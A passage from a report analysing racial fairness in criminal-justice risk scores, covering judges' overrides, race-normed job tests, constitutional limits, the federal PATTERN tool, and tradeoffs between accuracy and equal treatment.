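### What judges do with scores

Neither change matters much if judges ignore the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on how judges use risk scores and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial (n = 1,891), judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. But their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. This held across racial groups and for both men and women.

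Other studies suggest that judges respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant's race:

- In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to research that *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes. The tool was part of a bail reform, but racial disparities in release grew and the total number of releases did not.
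- In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score.
- In Cook County, Illinois, defendants' race was correlated with decisions to raise their predicted risk, a pattern that *Forks Over Knives* (2020) calls "override bias".

*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites two further studies as evidence that overrides more often favour white defendants and work against Black and Latino ones. These findings do not come from randomised trials, and judges may know things about a case that are missing from the researchers' data. Still, the findings are hard to dismiss because similar patterns appear in several places.

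The trial doesn't contradict them. It compared decisions with and without the tool, so if judges treat Black defendants more harshly in both situations, the comparison would show no effect.

Judges' overrides can undo part of an adjustment to the scores. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and accurate scores would lead the tool to recommend detaining 200 from Group A and 400 from Group B. A developer lowers Group B's scores so that the tool recommends detaining 200 from each. Judges follow all of those recommendations, but they also detain 10% of the people in Group A whom the tool recommends releasing, and 20% of those in Group B. They then detain 280 people from A and 360 from B. With accurate scores and the same override rates, they would have detained 280 and 520. The adjustment closes two-thirds of the gap, and the remaining difference of 80 people comes from the judges' overrides.

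Russell raises the related worry that a "high risk" label might lead to removal from home more often for Black teenagers than for white ones, even if the tool gives the label to equal shares of both groups. He cites research showing that people see Black youths as older, larger and more threatening than they are.

Forcing judges to follow the tool would remove this problem but create others. In Virginia, following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that by overriding it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although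 an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

A milder remedy is to require judges to explain their overrides, as Fisher and Kadane's guidelines do for unusual sentences. A judge who relies heavily on race would then have to give other reasons in writing, and a court could check whether those reasons appear equally often for Black and white defendants.

### When a high score brings help

So far, a high score has hurt the person who gets it. If it brings housing, drug treatment or a ride to court instead, lowering the score can take that help away. Suppose a city offers supported housing to everyone with a score of at least 0.5. With accurate scores, 200 people from Group A and 400 from Group B qualify. Lowering Group B's scores to match Group A's would spare some of its members jail if high scores led to detention, but here 200 of them would lose their housing. If the city raised Group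 A's scores instead, nobody would lose a place, but it would need 800 places rather than 600.

Russell argues that "much of the tension" over risk scores could ease if justice agencies used them to allocate resources and support people's development. He admits that this would be a major change for most agencies.

Mayson argues that a high risk of arrest is largely a product of disadvantage, so restraining people because of it deepens that disadvantage. Punishment may be a fitting response to a crime someone has committed, but the chance of a future crime can't justify it. The point of responding to risk is to prevent harm with the least burden, and she sees little evidence that electronic monitoring does this better than help with work, housing or addiction. If a high score brought that kind of help, even people wrongly rated high risk would benefit.

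She gives examples of programmes that already work this way. A federal court in Philadelphia runs one called Supervision to Aid Reentry for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent crime. At each session, participants tell a judge how they are doing, and the judge asks how the court can help. Volunteers and officials then help them find work and housing or recover a suspended driving licence. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. Some of that difference may come from who takes part. (Mayson once volunteered there.)

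New York City has a programme for people awaiting trial who would otherwise be in jail. Social workers refer them to services, remind them of court dates and check in with them up to once a week. In the third quarter of 2018, between 85% and 92% of participants in each borough came to court, and at least 90% avoided a new felony arrest. Mayson cites no comparison group for these figures, but they suggest that most such people will not disappear or commit serious crimes if released this way.

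### Choosing decisions by their consequences

A risk score doesn't show who would benefit most from help. Suppose one client has a 50% chance of coming to court without a ride and 55% with one, while another has a 70% chance without a ride and 95% with one. The first client is riskier, but a ride raises the second client's chance by five times as much. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) therefore propose starting from the results people want and looking for the decisions most likely to produce them. They treat fairness as one of those results instead of as a constraint on the scores.

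Their example is a program that gives people free rides to court. Someone who misses a court date can be arrested and jailed for weeks, and some people miss theirs because they have no transport. The obvious way to allocate the rides is to estimate how much each one would raise a client's chance of appearing, divide that by the cost of the ride, and fund the rides with the highest results until the money runs out.

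Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated this plan with 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. Vietnamese residents there tend to live further from the courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more. With a budget of about $80,000, the plan would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. This gap comes from the cost of rides rather than from risk scores, so equalising the scores wouldn't necessarily remove it.

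Their method lets policymakers put a value on closing the gap. It adds up the value of the rides and court appearances, and then subtracts a penalty for each group whose average spending differs from the overall average:

value of a plan = value of rides and appearances − penalty × difference in spending, summed over groups

Suppose one plan brings 100 more people to court but spends $1 per person more than average on one group and $1 less than average on another. A second plan brings 90 more people to court and spends the same per person on both. If we subtract 3 appearances for each dollar above or below the average, the first plan is worth 100 − 6 = 94 and is better than the second, which is worth 90. If we subtract 6 for each dollar, the first plan is worth only 88 and the second is better. Once someone has set this penalty, a computer can search for the best plan within the budget.

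In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) measure the effect of such a choice in an invented city. The city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, and its Black residents live further from the courthouse on average. The plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 additional appearances and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides produces 710 additional appearances, just under 3% fewer.

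When the researchers gave 144 Americans a similar choice, only 19% preferred the plan that minimised jailing overall. The most popular option was to divide the rides according to each group's share of the population, though many people wanted Black residents to get more than half of them.

Both simulations behind these figures make the generous assumption that everyone who gets a ride comes to court, but *Learning to Be Fair* cites earlier research suggesting that untargeted rides may not improve attendance at all. A real programme would have to measure the effect, and the paper proposes offering help to some people, seeing who responds and adjusting the plan as results come in.

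The same approach can apply to detention. Under Huq's test, the risk score stays accurate, and the threshold for detaining someone rises where detention would do more harm.

### When there isn't enough help

The weakness of a supportive response is that it needs funding. Mayson points to focused deterrence, a policing strategy in which police offer support to the people most likely to be involved in violence and threaten them with tougher punishment if they offend. She says the support tends to disappear in practice. Housing people costs more than threatening them, and most police officers and court staff are not social workers.

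Support can also come with conditions. The Philadelphia court imposes sanctions on participants who break its rules, though Mayson describes the rules as loose. If a stricter programme sent people to jail for missing appointments, a high score would again be partly a burden, and a racial gap in scores would put that burden on more people in one group.

Some detention will remain. Mayson accepts that a few people pose a threat that only detention can manage. Suppose a court offers support instead of detention to three-quarters of the people with a risk of 0.6 and detains the rest. It then detains 50 people from Group A instead of 200, and 100 from Group B instead of 400. The court detains far fewer people, but members of Group B are still twice as likely to be detained.

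If a support programme has only 300 places for the 600 people with a risk of 0.6, of whom 200 are in Group A and 400 in Group B, giving each group 150 places would again treat people with the same risk differently, but this time to Group B's disadvantage. Someone in Group B would have a 37.5% chance of a place, compared with 75% for someone in Group A.

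## Have institutions adjusted scores by race before, and does the law allow it?

In the 1980s the US government adjusted job seekers' test scores by race, and in 1991 Congress banned the practice. The ban covers only employment tests, but courts and prisons are still subject to the constitutional rule against racial classification by government. That rule allows some ways of narrowing a racial gap in risk scores and probably forbids others.

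### The job seekers' test

Local offices of the US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which measured cognitive, perceptual and physical skills, to decide which applicants to send to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores than white applicants, so an office that chose applicants from the highest raw score down would have sent very few Black and Hispanic applicants.

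The Employment Service therefore ranked each applicant only against people of the same group. According to *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, by a National Academies committee that reviewed the system in 1989, staff combined the test results into a score for each of five families of jobs. They then looked up where that score fell among Black, Hispanic or "other" workers who had taken the test in earlier studies. For one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups, so the office gave both a 70 and treated them as equals. Employers saw the 70 but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment.

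This is the rank-matching described earlier in the report, with one group's distribution as the standard. It cost little accuracy, mainly because the test wasn't very accurate to begin with. The committee put the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It then compared two ways of ranking applicants, using a lower correlation from the studies that reported results by race:

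| Applicants ranked by | Minority applicants referred when 20% of the majority are | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentile within group | 20% | 0.20 |

Under a second set of assumptions, in which the test somewhat overrated Black workers, the correlation fell further, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered a drop from 0.22 to 0.20 trivial for an employer who hires one in three applicants, but more serious for one with 10 or 20 good candidates for every job.

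### Why the committee supported an adjustment

The committee's main reason had to do with errors. It gives the example of 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first row suggests the test was unfair to Black carpenters, since half of the good ones would never have reached an employer, while the second suggests it was too generous to them. ProPublica and Northpointe had the same argument about COMPAS 27 years later.

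The National Academies committee found no bias in the test itself. Any imperfect test wrongly rejects more good workers from a group with lower average scores. But the committee thought that a test's errors shouldn't do the most harm to people already burdened by discrimination, so it recommended that score adjustments continue.

That argument supports a smaller adjustment as a test improves. If m is the gap between two groups' average scores and r is the correlation between scores and performance, the adjustment that gives equally good workers the same average score, whatever their group, is:

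adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

With a correlation of 0.3, the formula closes 91% of the gap, almost the same as ranking within groups. With a correlation of 0.5 it closes 75%, and with a perfect test it closes none. So the committee defended equal distributions because its argument led to roughly that result for a weak test, not for their own sake.

The committee also worried that employers could easily assume two people with a 70 had done equally well on the test. Applicants didn't know that the Employment Service had compared them only with their own group, which the committee called "deceptive". It proposed reporting two numbers instead: the applicant's percentile within a named group, and the chance that the applicant would be an above-average worker. Applicants in the middle of their own group's distribution would all have had a percentile of 50, but the reported chance would have been 40%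 for a Black applicant and 50% for a white applicant.

To protect white applicants, the committee suggested referring everyone who would qualify on either ranking. In its example, an employer who asked for four applicants would see six.

The committee rejected another method, which changed the questions rather than the scores. After five Black candidates failed an Illinois insurance licensing exam in 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on their behalf. The settlement required the test maker to prefer questions on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. Over three years the gap in results shrank only modestly. The committee also expected tests built this way to measure ability less well.

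### The ban, and what carries over to courts

Critics, among them a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination. Congress agreed, with almost no opposition from either party. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids anyone selecting or referring job applicants to adjust test scores, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress rejected treating individual applicants differently by race, even for a statistical reason as sound as the committee's.

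The committee's argument about errors applies quite well to risk tools, since they wrongly flag more people from the group with higher scores. The warning about misreading also applies, since a judge who sees a within-group percentile may mistake it for a probability.

Adjusting scores can do a different kind of harm in criminal justice than in hiring. If an adjusted score leads to a weaker hire, the employer gets less work done, but if it leads to the release of someone dangerous, a third person may be hurt. A court that applied the committee's compromise to the two groups of 1,000 people could release everyone who has a risk below 0.5 or is outside the riskiest 20% of their own group. Nobody in Group A would be worse off, but the result would be the same as lowering Group B's scores to match Group A's, with 120 more expected rearrests.

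### What the Constitution allows

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause binds states and counties, and a matching rule binds the federal government. When a government treats people differently because of their race, courts apply strict scrutiny, a test that few policies pass. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to it.

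A racial gap in results doesn't trigger this test by itself. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Black applicants' higher failure rate on a police recruitment test was not enough to make the test unconstitutional. Berk and colleagues point to *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite evidence of racial disparity in Georgia's death sentences, because he hadn't shown deliberate bias in his own case. So the Constitution does not require equal score distributions. A court may use an accurate tool that ignores race and gives Black defendants much higher scores, as long as nobody adopted it to disadvantage them.

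It is much harder for a government to use race to close the gap, particularly since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, that the programmes relied on stereotypes and that they had no end point. It also noted that in recent decades it had accepted only two other interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

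The ruling was about universities, so how it applies to risk scores has to be inferred. The three main designs are in quite different legal positions.

**Group-specific thresholds** are the most exposed to legal challenge. Two defendants with the same score get different treatment because of their race, and if jail places are limited, releasing one person means detaining another. Equal detention rates would at least be a measurable goal, but the Court has long called racial balancing for its own sake unconstitutional. Before the 2023 ruling, Berk and colleagues cited the legal scholar Pauline Kim for the view that the law "does not categorically prohibit race-consciousness". That is still true, but the law now allows it only in very narrow exceptions.

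Remedying identified discrimination is the most likely justification for adjusting scores by race. Suppose a judge has found that a police department unlawfully targeted Black residents for drug searches. A county might argue that it should discount Black defendants' drug arrests from that period. But it could instead discount every arrest from those searches, whatever the person's race, and under strict scrutiny a court would ask whether a race-neutral alternative like that would be enough.

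**Race as an input.** A tool can use race to decide how much other facts should count, and then apply one threshold to everyone. Hellman has argued that this may not be "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone differently because of race, and so may escape strict scrutiny. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* sets out her argument:

1. A racial classification is disparate treatment only if it affects people directly and relies on a generalisation about a racial group.
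2. The census classifies people by race, but its effects on any individual are remote, and courts allow it.
3. Police may use a witness's description of a suspect's race, because that isn't a generalisation about a group. Racial profiling is.
4. In a risk tool, race only determines which other facts count, so its effect on the defendant is remote.

The paper disputes the last step. The effects may well be remote while developers are building the tool. But once a court uses it, race can affect a defendant very directly. Changing only the defendant's recorded race can change "low risk" to "high risk", as in the earlier example of points for drug convictions. The paper concludes that if separate thresholds are disparate treatment, using race this way is too, though it suggests that moral differences between the two might help this use of race survive strict scrutiny.

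The reply seems right, and the 2023 ruling makes Hellman's position harder to defend. The variant described earlier is safer because no defendant's score depends on that defendant's own race. The model is trained with race as an input, and everyone is then scored using the same value for it.

Courts are more willing to allow risk scores that use sex than ones that use race. The federal prison tool discussed below has separate versions for men and women. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS scores because it made them more accurate, although the defendant hadn't raised an equal protection claim.

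A developer might compare several models that ignore race and pick one partly because its racial gap is smaller. The same formula and threshold then apply to everyone. The legal question is whether the developer's motive alone triggers strict scrutiny.

The closest case concerns a selective public high school in Fairfax County, Virginia. The county dropped the school's entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school, partly to make the school more diverse. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, but that refusal sets no national precedent. For now, this design has the best legal prospects of the three, though a future Court could decide that choosing a neutral rule for its racial effects is as suspect as using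 race.

None of this settles which kind of equality a developer should aim for. Mayson, writing before the 2023 ruling, found that the law gives no useful guidance on the choice, and she cited Huq for the same conclusion about constitutional law.

The law also does not settle what is right. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* treats a breach of the legal right to equal protection as strong evidence of a moral wrong, since the legal right presumably exists to protect a moral one. That is reasonable for separate racial thresholds, which face a legal objection and also treat equally risky people differently. It is less convincing for using race as an input. If a race-blind tool overstates the risk of Black defendants, the most direct way to treat equally risky people alike is to let the tool use race, which the law may forbid.

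### Disparate impact since 2025

Some statutes go further than the Constitution and impose disparate-impact liability, which restricts practices that have unequal effects, even unintended ones, without a good enough justification. For employment, Congress wrote this liability into the same 1991 Act that banned within-group scoring. An employer may therefore have to justify a test on which racial groups score differently, but may not close the gap by adjusting scores by race.

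For criminal justice, the main source was a set of regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers courts, police forces and other bodies that receive federal money. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could no longer sue under those regulations, so a defendant with an unjustifiably skewed score had to rely on a federal agency to enforce them.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to give enforcement low priority and the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the employment provisions of the 1991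 Act remain in force. But these changes removed most of the federal pressure on counties to justify racial gaps in their risk scores, though they didn't make those gaps fairer or forbid counties to look for race-blind tools with smaller ones.

### Ewert v. Canada

Canada's Supreme Court has considered a different complaint, that a prison service didn't know whether its tools worked for a minority group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to estimate his risk. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. A high score could affect his security level and his chances of parole.

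In 2018 the Court ruled in Ewert's favour by seven votes to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The Court found that the service had breached this duty, because it had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 and had done too little to check them. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners and, if necessary, change or drop them. The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's claims under Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights for lack of evidence.

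The service has since worked with the University of Regina on a risk assessment process designed for Indigenous prisoners. The judgment does not require the scores of Indigenous and other prisoners to be equally distributed.

### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

In the First Step Act of 2018, the US Congress required a risk tool for federal prisons and asked for more than accuracy. It also required annual tests of the tool's racial neutrality and the reduction of any disparities "to the greatest extent possible". The tool, called the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and other factors, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

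Here a lower risk score shortens time in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn 15. Prisoners generally must also be at minimum or low risk to use the credit for an earlier move to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release.

The Justice Department has revised the tool several times. Before it came into use in 2020, officials dropped inputs that critics thought widened racial gaps, such as age at first arrest. Reviewers then found coding and scoring errors, and in 2022 the department adopted a rebuilt version. At the same time, the Attorney General raised the minimum score for "medium" risk on the general reoffending tool for all prisoners, partly to reduce racial disparities. A separate tool for violent reoffending kept its old cut points, and prisoners are assigned the higher of their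 two risk levels.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimates the effect on the general tool using people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years:

| Men at minimum or low risk | Old cut points | New cut points |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

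The share in the lower levels rose for every group, but whether the gap between Black and white men narrowed depends on how it is measured. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower levels. The department gives the new ratio as 1.42, though its own percentages give 1.51. In percentage points, the gap shrank only from 24 to 22. In the higher levels, the gap widened by ratio, with Black men going from 1.54 to 1.64 times as likely as white men to be there.

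The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) counts the change as an improvement in racial disparities, but acknowledges that the same score still corresponded to different rearrest rates in different groups. Moving a cut point can't change the rearrest rates at a given score.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) measures both problems in 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. They left prison before PATTERN came into use, so reviewers calculated their scores afterwards, using the new cut points. On the general tool:

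| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 38.0% | 59.1% | 19.6% | 21.0% |
| Rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years | 43.2% | 50.0% | 34.2% | 26.6% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 11% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 64% | 57% |

The gap in risk levels between Black and white men was 21 percentage points, three times the gap in recorded reoffending. Black women were slightly more likely than white women to have a higher-risk level, although a smaller share of them were later rearrested or returned to custody.

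Part of the reason is that the general tool overestimates Black people's risk relative to white people's. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend by this measure, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. Correcting this would bring the men's distributions closer together while also making the scores more accurate.

The same principle would sometimes widen a racial gap. On the violence tool, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a violent rearrest, so a correction would raise their scores. On the general tool, Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. The tool already rates 65.3% of them medium or high risk, the largest share of any group of men, and a correction would raise that share. Someone who wants PATTERN corrected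 for Black prisoners for accuracy's sake has to accept these increases too, or give a different reason.

The National Institute of Justice is most concerned about these mismatches. It calls a difference in risk levels "differential impact" and doesn't consider it proof of bias on its own, because some differences between groups may be real. In effect, it holds that scores should mean the same thing for everyone, whether or not they are equally distributed. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, found PATTERN highly predictive of reoffending. They describe their study as the first external validation, although Labrecque and Hester are the consultants who carry out the government's annual reviews. The ACLU argues in its *PATTERN Public Comment* that nobody can settle whether the tool is fair until the department addresses the tool's errors,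 inputs and definition of reoffending.

The simplest correction would be to add or subtract points by race, but that design would probably have to survive strict scrutiny. The First Step Act's instruction to reduce disparities can't override the Constitution, and the Justice Department has said it will consider only "legally permissible options". That leaves changes that apply to everyone, such as advisers' suggestions to give convictions less weight as they age and to predict new convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to track reconvictions. A year later, the National Institute of Justice still couldn't say when the data would be ready or whether a tool built on them would work.

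## Why can computation not settle the question, and who should?

The law forbids some ways of narrowing a racial gap in risk scores, but it doesn't set how much accuracy to give up when using the ways it permits. A computer can calculate how much each reduction in the gap would lower accuracy. Whether the reduction is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much accuracy and equality matter, which a computer can't determine from arrest records.

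### Accuracy plus a weight

Developers can write the choice as a single quantity for a computer to make as small as possible:

objective = prediction error + weight × distance between the groups' score distributions

In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) use objectives of this form for credit scores. Training changes the model in small steps that lower the total. With a weight of zero, only prediction error counts. As the weight rises, training allows more error to make the distributions more similar. If a developer repeats the training with many weights and plots each model's error against its gap, the points trace a frontier, the least error achievable at each size of gap. A tighter limit on the gap can never reduce this least error because, according to *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), every model that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

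The two groups of 1,000 people, whose average scores are 10 points apart, show what a weight does. Moving their scores a fraction f of the way to equality adds 0.0065 × f² to the mean squared error and leaves a squared distance of 0.026 × (1 − f)². The total is smallest when f = 4 × weight / (1 + 4 × weight):

| Weight on the squared distance | How far the scores should move | Gap between average scores |
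|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 10 points |
| 1/12 | A quarter of the way | 7.5 points |
| 1/4 | Halfway | 5 points |
| 3/4 | Three-quarters of the way | 2.5 points |

No finite weight on the squared distance produces full equality, but a weight of 1/12 on the plain distance is enough. A weight therefore can't be interpreted until someone has chosen how to measure the gap, and two developers who both report a weight of 1/12 could build very different tools.

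### From a weight to an exchange rate

Few legislators could say how much weight they would put on a squared distance, but they might find it easier to argue about rearrests and detentions. If the court with 600 places looks only at risk, it detains 200 people from Group A and 400 from Group B. If it instead releases someone from B with a risk of 0.6 and detains someone from A with a risk of 0.3, it can expect 0.3 more rearrests, and the gap between the groups' detention rates shrinks by 0.2 percentage points. Each percentage point cut from the gap therefore adds 1.5 expected rearrests, all the way from 20 points to zero.

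A computer can calculate that narrowing the gap by one point would result in 1.5 more rearrests, but it can't determine how many more rearrests officials would accept in exchange. If they would accept two, the court should detain 300 people from each group, but if they would accept only one, it should leave the gap as it is.

The number of extra rearrests per point also depends on what else the court can change. With 400 or 800 places, it is zero. If the court can leave places empty, it could close the gap by releasing 200 people from Group B and detaining nobody in their place. This would add 6 rearrests per point but also avoid 10 detentions per point. If a crime is twice as bad as a detention, the net harm equals one rearrest per point, which is less than the harm from the swap. If a crime is four times as bad, the swap does less harm.

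In their Broward County study, Corbett-Davies and colleagues instead maximised public safety subject to a limit on racial disparities. Like a weight, the limit determines how much safety to give up to reduce disparities, and someone has to choose it. They estimated a 9% rise in violent crime, which works out at about 0.4% for each percentage point of the gap in detention rates.

A developer who never mentions equality has in effect chosen a weight of zero. There may be good reasons for that choice, such as the argument from equal risk, which holds that a court shouldn't treat equally dangerous people differently to improve a statistic. But this is a moral argument, and the data can't show that it is right. A weight of zero is also more extreme than a court needs to justify detaining 200 people from A and 400 from B. The court need only believe that narrowing the gap by one percentage point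 is worth less than 1.5 rearrests. Someone whose weight is zero would keep an input that improves predictions very slightly, however much it widens the gap.

### What someone must choose first

Someone has to decide which event to predict, which groups to compare, and how bad one kind of error is compared with another before a computer can draw any frontier. In some cases, such as Fisher and Kadane's sentencing guidelines, someone also has to decide which group's treatment should be the standard.

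Choosing which groups to compare is difficult. A tool could give Black and white people similar scores overall but give young Black men and young white men very different scores. Adding more characteristics quickly multiplies the number of groups. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, estimate that combining the usual survey categories for religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation could produce more than a thousand groups of considerable size. Each group adds constraints, and eventually no useful model can meet them all.

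A model can give one kind of error more weight than another without anyone choosing the weights. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, built separate models for 13,396 Black and 6,604 white people at arraignment. They tuned the models to be fair by one measure, so that a forecast of "no violent arrest" was right about equally often for Black people (93%) and white people (94%). The false positive rate was 24% for Black people and 2% for white people, while the false negative rate was 49% for Black people and 93% for white people. The model for Black people made about 4.2 false alarms for every violent arrest it missed, while the model for white people missed about 3.1 violent arrests for every false alarm. In practice, the tuning unintentionally treated a missed violent arrest as far more serious when the person was Black.

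### Testing the claim that computation can't decide

Russell asks whether developers should give up some accuracy to make score distributions more similar, and answers that "there is no computational solution to this question." He points to three facts about a community that carry over into a model: racial groups have different rates of rearrest, the inputs that predict rearrest are correlated with race, and both patterns are connected to historical inequality. A model can reproduce these facts or depart from them, but they don't determine which it should do.

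Berk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the statistical side. They want developers to quantify each tradeoff, such as how many more armed robberies a tool would fail to anticipate in return for a given reduction in disparity. They argue that stakeholders and the political process should decide how many are worth accepting, not criminologists, statisticians or computer scientists. *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risks Assessments* (2017) likewise leaves the balancing to "legal and legislative procedures".

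Measurement alone cannot determine the weight. Even if researchers measured all the harm from additional crime and all the effects of racial gaps in detention on families, neighbourhoods and trust in the courts, finding the weight that does the least harm overall would require a common scale for a lost job, an assault and a loss of trust. Choosing that scale means deciding how much each of them matters. The method also assumes that only consequences count, which a supporter of equal treatment for equal risk would deny.

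So Russell and Berk are right about choices between points on the frontier. Computation can still settle many disagreements, because it can test factual premises. One example is the claim that equalising detention always hurts the group with higher scores. Whether that is true depends on how much crime stays within groups.

Computation can also rule out options that are worse on both accuracy and fairness. Tools in use can fall far short of the best possible models, so some changes can improve both. Correcting the federal prison tool's scores for Black men, for instance, would improve accuracy and narrow the gap. Russell writes that maximising any one kind of fairness must reduce accuracy, which may be true of the best possible models.

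Even near the frontier, the first improvements in fairness may reduce accuracy very little. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) added a weighted fairness penalty to models for six datasets, including one of 3,373 people from Broward County. Their penalties compare people from different groups who had the same outcome, so they don't directly measure the distance between distributions. In the Broward data, the researchers could reduce one of these penalties with almost no loss of accuracy up to a point, after which the loss rose steeply. In four of the other datasets, the loss rose at a fairly steady rate. At very high weights, every model gave everyone the same score. When the initial loss is this small, anyone who values equality even slightly should accept it, but deciding how much of the steeper loss to accept requires a judgement about values.

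### Many equally accurate models

Research on model multiplicity shows that there is often no single most accurate model. Rearrest is hard to predict, so two models can be right equally often while making mistakes about different people. If each is wrong about 30% of people and their mistakes never overlap, they disagree about 60%.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, searched for fairer models among similarly accurate ones. They used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, with 43 facts about each prisoner. The models predicted whether a person would return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. They compared groups by age, sex and nationality, not race, and looked at error rates instead of score distributions.

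Singh and Castillo first looked for the most accurate simple points system, then searched among systems within one percentage point of its accuracy on the training data for those with the smallest gaps in error rates. Ten runs produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison.

For the best of the fairer models, the largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 5 percentage points. But the ordinary points system's largest gap was only about 6 points on the same people, with considerable variation between runs, so the search for fairer models added little. The ordinary system's largest gap had been 30 points on the training data, and most of that gap disappeared on new cases without any attempt to reduce it. The study shows that such a search is feasible, but not that large racial gaps will usually disappear without a loss of accuracy.

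Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for 91% of people, but only about 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. For the other 30%, most of them close to the cut point, the label depended on which model the prison service used.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Their error rates imply these results for every 1,000 people released:

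| | RisCanvi | Ordinary points system | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled likely to return | 82 | 546 | 397 |
| Labelled likely to return, but did not | 37 | 305 | 197 |
| Labelled unlikely to return, but did | 244 | 49 | 90 |
| Labels that matched the outcome | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

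The lowest-score rule was right more often than the ordinary system, partly because the training data contained too many people who had returned to prison, which made the models too pessimistic. It was right about as often as RisCanvi, but labelled nearly five times as many people likely to return. Singh and Castillo prefer it because of its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of returners and the share of non-returners that a model gets right. With a return rate of 29%, a missed return counts about 2.4 times as much as a false alarm in this measure. Someone who thinks false alarms are worse could use the same results to justify keeping RisCanvi, despite its larger gaps.

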